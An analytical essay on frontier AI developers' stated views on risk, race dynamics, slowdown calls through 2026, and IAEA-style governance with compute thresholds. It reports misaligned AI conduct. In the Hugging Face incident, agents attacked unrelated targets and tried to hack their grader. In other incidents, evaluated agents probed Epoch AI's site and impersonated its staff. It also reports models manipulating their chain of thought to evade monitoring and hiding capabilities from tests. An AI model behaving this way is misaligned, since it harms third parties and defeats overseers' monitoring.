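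Anthropic also warned in 2023 that AI might speed up AI research and make the transition especially fast. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that AI systems had begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Amodei thought this was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

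### Why a capable system need not be a harmful one

Suppose that in 2023 two people both gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2033. One thought such AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it came, and the other thought 1%. Their overall estimates of a catastrophe by this route were therefore 2% and 0.1%. If human-level AI then arrives, those estimates rise to 20% and 1%. Both people should be ten times as worried as before, but they still disagree just as much about the AI's effects, because its arrival has not shown which of them was right.

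The successful forecasts show that sceptics were wrong to dismiss the danger on the grounds that AI would never become capable enough. Sceptics who expected capable AI but thought people could control it may still be right. Researchers can settle that only by studying how capable systems behave and how well people contain them.

The most worrying evidence of this kind is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked another company without being told to. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

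The incident is good evidence that leading models can be seriously misaligned. Amodei's estimate of the damage goes beyond that evidence, because he assumes that the agents become more capable while their alignment and other people's defences stay much the same. Even on that assumption, the loss he describes would be catastrophic but not existential.

Smaller incidents have continued. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents taking part in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access any private data.

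Some evidence is more reassuring. Stewart's newsletter links to data on whether AI's growing skill at hacking affects people's lives. The link's web address describes cyber incidents as flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but attackers may need more than a few months to make use of a new tool. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, in October 2026, also judged the current risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. That judgment becomes less reassuring as models reach the capabilities that were forecast.

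### How OpenAI and Anthropic described the danger later

In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". This is still a precaution, like Altman's 2023 sentence, but "catastrophic" is milder than "existential". The new wording is only weak evidence that OpenAI changed its view, because an existential risk is also catastrophic. OpenAI added that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it robustly, and named bioterrorism and self-improving AI as areas where governments would need to coordinate.

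OpenAI also set out two ways of thinking about AI. In one, AI is a "normal technology" that spreads slowly enough for society to adapt with the usual tools of public policy. In the other, superintelligence develops at a speed humanity has never experienced, and ordinary regulation may not do much. OpenAI said the first view roughly fit the systems of 2025, much as it had compared the systems of 2023 with other internet technologies.

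In 2023, OpenAI said the danger it feared would come from systems that did not yet exist. In September 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its own policy on severe risks. By its own classification, OpenAI was selling a model with one of the abilities it feared most, and was relying on safeguards to prevent harm.

Anthropic's list of dangers has changed less since 2023 than its view of how near they are. In September 2026 Amodei named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and warned that commercial competition could make all of them worse. Most of this was already in Core Views. But in 2023 Anthropic wrote about the coming decade, while Amodei wrote about the next 6 to 12 months and called for slower progress in response.

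Amodei has also changed how he explains the uncertainty. Core Views describes the difficulty of alignment as a fact about the world that researchers must discover, and in its pessimistic scenario no amount of care would make very advanced AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, though never zero.

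The two accounts are compatible if alignment is difficult but possible, because careful choices would then determine whether it succeeds. They conflict if the pessimistic scenario is true, because the only safe choice would then be not to build AI. Amodei says he believes that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In 2023 the company promised to assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence against one.

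Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight.

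## Whether building frontier AI can make it safer

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned in 2023 that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and both went on building it. Their shared justification has three premises:

1. Other developers will build very powerful AI whatever this company does.
2. People can learn how to make such AI safe only by studying the most capable models or by watching the public use them.
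3. The world is safer with a careful developer at the front than with a careless one.

If all three are true, a careful company that stopped would give up its influence and its best source of knowledge, and others would build the dangerous technology anyway. But the argument also depends on the assumption that a company joining the race doesn't speed it up so much that the lost time outweighs what the company learns. Neither company defended this assumption at length, and most of the critics attack it.

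| Premise | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Others will build it | Its main argument in May 2023, based on falling costs and a growing number of builders | Mostly assumed. Anthropic might have preferred a transition lasting centuries, but prepared for the one it expected |
| The knowledge comes from frontier models or real use | Altman's main argument in February, with the emphasis on release | Its main argument, with the emphasis on experiments |
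| A careful developer should be at the front | Implied by Altman's fear of an autocratic regime with a decisive lead | Implied by its fear that the most safety-conscious researchers would fall far behind |

Anthropic's argument for building frontier AI depends most on the premise that frontier models can teach researchers things about safety that smaller models can't. Anthropic conceded that an experimental approach to safety does not in itself require frontier models and that smaller ones could conceivably be enough, but it did not believe they were. If it was wrong, it would lose its main reason for building. OpenAI's argument depends more on the claim that others will build AI anyway, because only competition can justify how fast OpenAI builds.

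### The oil company

The blogger Scott Alexander responded to Altman's February essay in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil releasing an excellent statement on climate change, firmly promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased at first, but then wonder whether climate change becomes a threat at any single moment, whether that moment has already passed, and why the company plans to keep pumping oil until then.

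Alexander admits the comparison is unfair in one respect. Every half degree of warming does some harm, whereas AI may do very little harm until it reaches a certain level of capability. A company could therefore have good reasons to build harmless chatbots now and become careful later.

The critics reply, Alexander writes, that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline", meaning that they bring forward the date of dangerous AI. In 2022 the forecasting website Metaculus put superintelligence at around 2043. By early 2023 its forecast was 2031. That would give alignment researchers 8 years instead of 20, so they would have to achieve 2.5 times as much each year to make the same progress. Alexander thought the forecast had moved too far, and OpenAI was presumably not responsible for all of the change. Even so, a company in OpenAI's position has to show that stronger models speed up safety research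 by more than they shorten the time left for it.

Alexander also points out that Altman's case for a gradual transition does not justify a fast one. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. ChatGPT, the new Bing and GPT-4 all came out within four months. OpenAI's best reply is that competitors would soon overtake a company that waited so long. That may well be true, but it makes the case for iterative deployment depend on the claim that others will build AI anyway.

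### Whether early releases buy time

Alexander suspected that OpenAI had better arguments than the ones it had published, and he set out three that he had heard in debates.

In the race argument, if careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they can slow down by two years in total without falling behind. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years to study how to stop chatbots from using offensive language, while slowing down just before dangerous systems arrive would give them two more years with models that resemble those systems. According to this argument, careful developers should therefore go at full speed now and slow down later.

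The compute argument is about how long AI would take to go from slightly smarter than people to vastly smarter. If researchers find the most efficient algorithms early, further progress will require bigger computers, which take a long time to build and are hard to hide. If they don't, a slightly superhuman AI might find those algorithms itself and improve very quickly on the computers it already has.

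The fire alarm argument is that some AI system will eventually do something frightening enough to make governments and companies act together. It would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before.

In each case, developers give up time now to gain time later. This works only if they do gain it, if a little time later is worth a lot of time now, and if everyone involved behaves well at the end. Alexander doubted all three. DeepMind had once thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up, and within months of OpenAI's advances, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. Alignment researchers told him they already had their hands full with existing models. And the companies would have to start putting safety ahead of products just when those products were most valuable.

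His evidence suggests that OpenAI had no secure lead to draw on, but if three other companies could match its models within months, they were probably close to building similar models anyway. Anthropic's experience also suggests that one company achieves little by holding back a model. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and didn't release it then, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic delayed the public race by little more than half a year at most.

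Releasing an AI system can still make a race worse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, one reader accepted that developers might find it easier to coordinate around an early AGI, but only if they tried. This reader thought ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and made coordination harder. Another noted that OpenAI had described postponing GPT-4 to avoid accelerating the field, which fits poorly with a strategy of hurrying.

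### When delay leads to a sudden jump

Altman prefers an early AGI partly because of the compute overhang, the computing power that developers could suddenly put to use after a delay. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has been rising by about 49% a year. If developers stopped training larger models for two years and then resumed with the same budget, they could use about 2.2 times as much compute as before. After a ten-year pause, they could use about 54 times as much. Society would then face in one jump advances that it could otherwise have adapted to in steps.

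The danger of a compute overhang is that AI capabilities could jump suddenly when a pause ends. Developers would have no more compute after the pause than if they had carried on, and safety researchers would have had extra years to prepare. The overhang is therefore a drawback to weigh against the benefits of a delay, and does not by itself show that delay is harmful.

The argument fails if developers resume gradually. An agreement that limited how fast they could scale up after a pause would prevent the jump, and Altman himself suggested limiting the growth of compute. The argument is also weaker if the pause slows chipmakers, who improve AI chips so quickly largely because AI companies buy so many. One reader on LessWrong distinguished two ways AGI could be ten years away: researchers could keep working and need ten years to succeed, or they could stop for ten years and then build it almost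 at once. Only the second involves the jump that Altman feared, so a later arrival is not dangerous in itself.

Building frontier AI quickly has not used up the world's spare computing power either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If someone discovered a much more efficient algorithm tomorrow, there would be a great deal of hardware to run it on.

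OpenAI has also been adding to the stock of computers. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a LessWrong post, reports in a later update that the company had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. If OpenAI had to stop training at a critical point, the computers it had ordered would become an overhang.

People sometimes use "overhang" to mean that running a model takes little computing power compared with training it, as a comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, explains. Once a developer finishes a powerful model, anyone who has its parameters can run many copies. That is true whether the model arrives early or late, so it is no reason to hurry.

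The overhang argument is strongest against a long pause by only a few careful companies, because chips would keep improving and less careful developers could use them.

### What weaker models can teach

In *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, a response to a draft of Altman's essay, Nate Soares called the case for learning by deployment a possible rationalisation for continuing the "fun/cool work" of making models more capable. He pointed out that researchers can also learn from a system by studying how it works inside, without releasing it. The draft had said that a gradual transition allows OpenAI "to learn as much as we can from our deployments". Altman dropped those words from the published essay and kept only the transition's benefits to society.

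Soares also doubted that a series of releases would smooth out the sudden changes he expected. He liked in principle the idea of slowing down at critical junctures, but the only plan he had heard for it was to keep deploying models and hope to learn something. He thought Altman had reworded several sentences to accommodate views like Soares's without engaging with the arguments.

A LessWrong reader partly defended Altman, arguing that if the great danger is that people cannot use trial and error, it is "not crazy" to look for a way to make trial and error possible instead of trying to work out everything in advance. Soares could reply that this is a good reason to look for a way but is not evidence that OpenAI has found one.

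The best evidence that building frontier AI can make it safer came later, from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Researchers could not develop this method properly until companies had built models that reasoned in this way. It became one of their most important safety tools, but he reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any. So some safety knowledge seems to require frontier models, but it may not stay useful for long if the models keep improving quickly.

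In September 2026, Amodei defended the pace of AI development in 2023 on similar grounds. He wrote that people who wanted to slow down then could not say what they would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and called the models available in 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

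This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's plans in 2023. It intended to train small, harmless models to be deceptive so that it could study the problem early, and it had already extended its interpretability work to small language models. If those experiments were worth doing, more time for them would have been useful. It is more plausible that a year of safety research is worth more in 2026 than it was in 2023, and the race argument depends only on this weaker claim.

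### Whether a careful leader makes its rivals careful

Andy Matuschak complained that Core Views ignores incentives and effects on rivals. His complaint bears on the third premise, that a careful developer should be at the front. If other laboratories ignored Anthropic's safety research, its care would make only its own models safer, and those models would still add to the competition. He thought any claim to resist the pressure to go faster needed a long justification, and asked why people shouldn't simply call for a complete halt to Anthropic's work.

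He quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who thought Anthropic's plan was to do a lot of capabilities research to have "a seat at the table" when AI became dangerous, and then to be more careful than everyone else. Habryka did not think such a plan had to fail, but he thought it relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without that trust the company was only one more competitor in an arms race.

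Both Habryka and Alexander had in mind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder talked persuasively about doing good while the company committed fraud. The comparison is a reminder that outsiders can learn little from a well-written statement of good intentions about whether a company will keep to them. It is not evidence that the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic are dishonest.

Anthropic's fullest answer came in November 2026. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy responsible practices because they help to attract staff, customers and good publicity. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is the account of rivals that Matuschak found missing, though it rests largely on Amodei's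 own observations.

There is at least one public example of a rival copying Anthropic. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same. Making that promise was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so the example does not show that rivals would also slow down if Anthropic did.

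Amodei writes that the race to the top works best for a leading company, but he concedes the critics' main point, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In 2023 Anthropic argued only that it should not fall far behind. Its theory now gives it a reason to lead, which makes the objection about lost time more serious than when Matuschak wrote.

Pachocki gives another reason for careful developers to stay ahead, which is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems against other AI. He calls this the strongest reason he knows for training much smarter models quickly. But every developer can reason this way, and each new model built for defence may give others a reason to build a stronger one. Pachocki recognises this danger and warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

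### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

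On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also endorsed the appeal, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

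Amodei had sounded quite different in January, when he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He could fairly say that the evidence had changed by September. The Hugging Face attack resembled the alarm in Alexander's fire alarm argument, since it was frightening but limited and led rivals to call for restraint. But the warning was short, because Amodei feared enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, which is much closer to Alexander's five months than to his five years.

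Amodei wrote that pacing AI development does not mean halting training or technical progress, and Altman also said that it does not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Neither chief executive named a rate of progress that would be slow enough. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits with help from their governments, which would then negotiate with authoritarian governments. He hoped for an international "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

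Altman had written in 2023 that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", though this was not strictly a promise to slow down. The September statements partly fulfilled this proposal, because the leaders of two rival companies publicly agreed that such a juncture had come. However, the companies did not coordinate by adopting a common limit.

Coordinating would also have been difficult. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under US antitrust law, citing the companies' public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. When AI companies asked for an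 exemption so they could slow down together, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have a cost but to be worth it. OpenAI and Anthropic each took some steps alone. OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic said at the end of November it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. This delay is real but small if the compute used for the largest models grows fivefold a year, since that is growth of about 20% in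 six weeks.

Pausing one kind of training may not slow a company much. When OpenAI restricted itself in the summer, "the compute moved rather than stopped", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

OpenAI argued in May 2023 that it would be extremely hard to stop superintelligence, but it never quite claimed that slowing down was infeasible. In the same post, it suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the same distinction in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers must slow down.

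The statements weaken a cruder version of the first premise, that no company can slow down because its rivals won't. OpenAI and Anthropic are among each other's closest rivals. If both would rather go more slowly, they could agree to do so, which would remove some of the pressure that each describes.

Whether they could keep such an agreement depends on what each would do if the other slowed down. If each would slow down too, they mainly need a reliable way to check on each other, which the outside evaluators might provide. If each would rather race ahead while the other waited, somebody would have to enforce the agreement. The head of either kind of company could have published what Altman and Amodei did, so we can't tell from their statements which kind they lead. An agreement between the two also would not bind Chinese developers, whom Bessent had in mind.

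So far, the calls of September 2026 have done neither. They are best seen as the start of a test of whether the companies will behave well when the stakes rise, which was Alexander's last condition. Amodei is proposing to spend time on safety once the models are worth studying, as the race argument always required.

### What evidence would settle the question

The premise about knowledge is the easiest to test. Researchers could find out which models people first used to develop the most useful safety methods. If most of the methods would have worked on models a generation or two behind the frontier, a careful company could have learned nearly as much without leading. Companies could also give outside researchers full access to older models and check whether the researchers' findings hold for the newest ones.

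Testing whether slowing down is feasible would require the leading companies to keep growth in their training compute below its trend for a year or more. Evaluators would have to confirm that the companies had not just moved the work elsewhere. They would also need to check that the models' abilities were growing more slowly, because better algorithms can replace compute. The claim that restraint is futile would look wrong if other developers slowed down too or failed to close the gap, and much stronger if they quickly caught up.

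Amodei thinks one or two more years of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A slowdown that produced better ways to detect hidden goals, or training methods that kept working on stronger models, would support his view. If the extra time produced little, both the delay and the frontier models he wants to study during it would be worth less than he hopes.

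None of this would show whether OpenAI and Anthropic were right to start building. That depends on how quickly others would have advanced without them, which no one can test.

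## Whether an agency modelled on the IAEA could govern AI

Rival developers can keep an agreement to slow down only if they can check on each other, and perhaps only if somebody can act against a company that cheats. In the May post, OpenAI proposed an international authority to do both, "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts".

### What OpenAI proposed

The authority would inspect, audit and test the most capable systems, restrict their deployment and set their security levels. It would find these systems mainly by tracking compute and energy use.

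The proposed route began with voluntary rules, followed by national rules and then the international body. This order is practical because a treaty can take years and the agency would start with rules that somebody had already tried. But careful companies and countries would bear the burden first, while their rivals waited.

OpenAI suggested coordinating the leading developers through either a joint government project or a cap on the yearly growth of AI capability. Inspectors would have few places to visit under a joint project, but companies would have to give up their most valuable work, and whoever ran the project would hold enormous power. A cap would require measuring capability inside each company, and OpenAI did not suggest a unit.

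### How the IAEA works

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its statute charges it with spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checking that countries do not turn civilian material into weapons. A country's duty to admit inspectors comes from a separate safeguards agreement with the agency, not from membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign such an agreement, covering all its nuclear material.

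Most of the work is bookkeeping. A country reports how much uranium and plutonium it has, in what form and where. Inspectors check these records against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anything has moved between visits. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so if a plant's records show 100 kilograms and inspectors can find only 91, the plant has to explain a shortfall large enough to make one.

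The IAEA can't fine a country or close a plant. Its board of 35 member countries can report a breach to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

This system has failed at both detection and enforcement. Before 1991, Iraq ran an undeclared weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. Enforcement failed in North Korea. Inspectors' measurements in 1992 suggested that the government had made more plutonium than it admitted. The board reported the case to the Security Council the next year, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

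### Powers the IAEA does not have

| What OpenAI proposed | The IAEA's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Visits to nuclear sites, under an agreement with the country |
| Require audits | Checks on a country's records of its nuclear material |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Published standards, which are generally advice, and safety reviews at a country's invitation |
| Restrict deployment | None in general. National regulators decide whether a reactor may run |
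| Set levels of security | Advice. Each country is responsible for guarding its own material |
| Cover any project above a threshold | No inspection of the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers |

The IAEA has somewhat wider powers over projects it assists, but those projects are a small part of the world's nuclear industry. OpenAI asked for something closer to a national nuclear regulator with worldwide authority, which could forbid a company in any country from releasing a product.

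The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. IAEA inspectors work mainly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France made no such promise, and they choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China. An AI authority that treated those two countries the way the IAEA does would miss almost everything OpenAI was worried about.

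### How far the comparison holds

Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium, which is itself the dangerous material. Compute is only an ingredient, and the same chips can train a weather model or a superintelligence and look no different afterwards. Inspectors would therefore need trustworthy records of what the chips had done, as well as a count of them.

A large data centre is at least as hard to hide as a nuclear plant, because it needs a great deal of electricity and cooling. Satellites can find the building but can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so the detection OpenAI had in mind would do little more than locate sites for inspectors to visit.

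The IAEA can look for a gap in the accounts if someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage considers an agency with access to the supply chains for compute, so that it would know where the biggest data centres are, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium. Its inspectors would check that chips were not disappearing and that nobody was carrying models out on thumb drives, and they would audit the systems that companies trained or ran there. Counting chips is the part most like existing safeguards. Guarding the models is harder, because after a single successful theft nobody can recover every copy.

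Countries also had reasons to accept nuclear inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. OpenAI did not say what a country would get for letting foreigners inspect its most valuable computers, or what would happen if it refused.

The comparison is least encouraging on enforcement. If an AI authority reported breaches to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against their own developers. Countries may also act without the Council. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and within two weeks Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which left inspectors with less information than before.

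### The critics of 2023 and the other designs

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, joined Altman in suggesting an agency like the IAEA for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023) later argued in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, that AI and nuclear technology are very different and that the nuclear model would suit AI poorly.

A commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, concluded more bluntly that if the people sounding the alarm about AI are right and try to fix it with something like the IAEA, "then we're already doomed". This is a fair objection, particularly to the May post, because OpenAI justified the agency by the possibility of existential risk. The IAEA has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries down to nine, which is a considerable success if the aim is to make nuclear war less likely.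 But an agency that failed to stop even one uncontrollable superintelligence might have no chance to correct its mistake.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because even an imperfect agency could lower the chance of disaster and might give governments earlier warning. Its critics would need to show that some other arrangement would lower that chance further.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included Brundage and other staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes four possible bodies: a scientific commission like the one that assesses climate change, an organisation to set and perhaps monitor standards, a partnership to develop and share advanced AI, and a joint safety research project. The authority OpenAI suggested most resembles the standards organisation, and the joint government project it suggested resembles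 the partnership.

Ho and colleagues described several levels of monitoring. Countries might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. An international body might instead check whether each country has adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether it enforces them, as existing bodies do for aviation and shipping. Under the most intrusive option, inspectors would look for large data centres and enter them, which is partly what the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues warned that more intrusive monitoring is harder for countries to agree on.

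Robert Trager and colleagues developed a version of the aviation approach in *International governance of civilian AI* (August 2023). An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. To be certified, a country would need to regulate its own developers to an agreed standard. Other countries could refuse imports that depended on AI from an uncertified country and stop selling that country specialised chips. The organisation would therefore check regulators' work and seldom need to see a company's model.

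This certification scheme deals with two weaknesses of the nuclear comparison. Countries would have a commercial reason to join, and they could enforce the rules themselves without a Security Council vote. Countries already keep unsafe airlines out of their airspace in a similar way. But a certificate is only as reliable as the national regulator behind it, and Trager and his colleagues left out military AI. Small countries also seem unlikely to refuse every product that depends on American AI, now that so many products do.

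*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives chips a larger role. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules, which might include reports on the use of data centres and approval before some training runs or releases. A country without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The paper also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together in a public-private project. This project would include fewer countries than the one in the May post, which "major governments around the world" would set up, and China would have an obvious reason to build a rival. The plan also depends on the United States and a few other countries continuing to control the supply of chips.

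Secrecy complicates all these designs. Ho and colleagues noted that a country might fear that others were cheating and that inspectors would pass its secrets to an adversary. They suggested that automated monitoring might examine a large training run without revealing its contents. They were cautious about the diplomacy, because negotiators found verification very difficult for chemical weapons and never agreed on it for biological ones.

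### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Any of these bodies would have to decide which projects to watch. The usual starting point is training compute, because developers can calculate it before they begin. It is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

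6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, is about this size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Training the model in the example would take 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of the Californian one. With the same training text, the model would need about 111 billion parameters to reach the European threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach the Californian one.

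However, developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of about three each year. The next table starts from the 5 × 10²⁶ operations it took to train Grok 4 and shows what an equally capable model would need in later years if this trend continued. It assumes 100 days of training on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, and use about 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, including cooling.

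| Years after Grok 4 | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 68 megawatts |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 23 megawatts |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 | 2.5 megawatts |

An equally capable model would fall below the Californian threshold after about a year and a half and below the European one after about three and a half years. After four years, it would need slightly less compute than the 70-billion-parameter model above. By then, the energy use that OpenAI hoped to track would match that of a fairly ordinary data centre, and newer chips would use even less.

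Epoch AI's researchers thought the compute needed to train a model of a given capability might halve every 5 months or only every 14, so it could be anywhere from one year to almost three before a model like Grok 4 can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the improvements that reduce compute may work only for very large models. But according to McCandlish, most of the Claude models of 2026 are already below that threshold.

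Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, and many organisations could afford it. An authority could keep covering the same level of capability by cutting its threshold by two thirds every year, but it would have to inspect many more sites.

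Which projects an agency would need to inspect depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it is far ahead of everybody's defences, inspectors can keep watching the largest projects and let older capabilities spread. But a model that can help design a pathogen nobody can stop remains dangerous even after better models exist. The agency would then need to find ever smaller projects, becoming more like the "global surveillance regime" that OpenAI said a ban would require.

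### Measuring capability instead

Microsoft anticipated this problem in the Blueprint. It wanted regulators to start with a compute threshold but move quickly to one based on capabilities that matter for safety and security. It admitted that a capability threshold would be more complicated and need more research.

A capability threshold is much closer than a compute threshold to what regulators care about, but they can test a model only once it exists, and a model that detects the test may not show everything it can do. Regulators could use both measures, first using compute to predict which models will be powerful and then testing those models to decide which rules should apply. They could still miss a powerful model that needed little compute, unless developers also had to report unexpected results.

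OpenAI's proposed cap on yearly progress would need the same kind of measure. Training compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, and if better algorithms make each operation three times as effective each year, the combined growth is fifteenfold. If developers agreed to stop increasing compute entirely, better algorithms would still give threefold growth, which is about 40% of the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. The true figure might be lower, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, but capability could clearly keep growing under a cap on compute.

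In November 2026 OpenAI finally suggested a unit for the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman had proposed. Constantin reports that the two backed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity the week before and published the company's own scores.

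Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a more efficient algorithm improves the score, so developers can't use one to keep a model under the limit. Evaluators would have to test every model on the same text and make sure that nobody had trained on it. The bigger weakness, which Anthropic's forecast also had in 2023, is that nobody can tell from a prediction score which dangerous skills a model has. Reinforcement learning may also add skills without making the model better at predicting ordinary text. Altman and Brockman partly allowed for this by saying that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

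### How far the three steps have got

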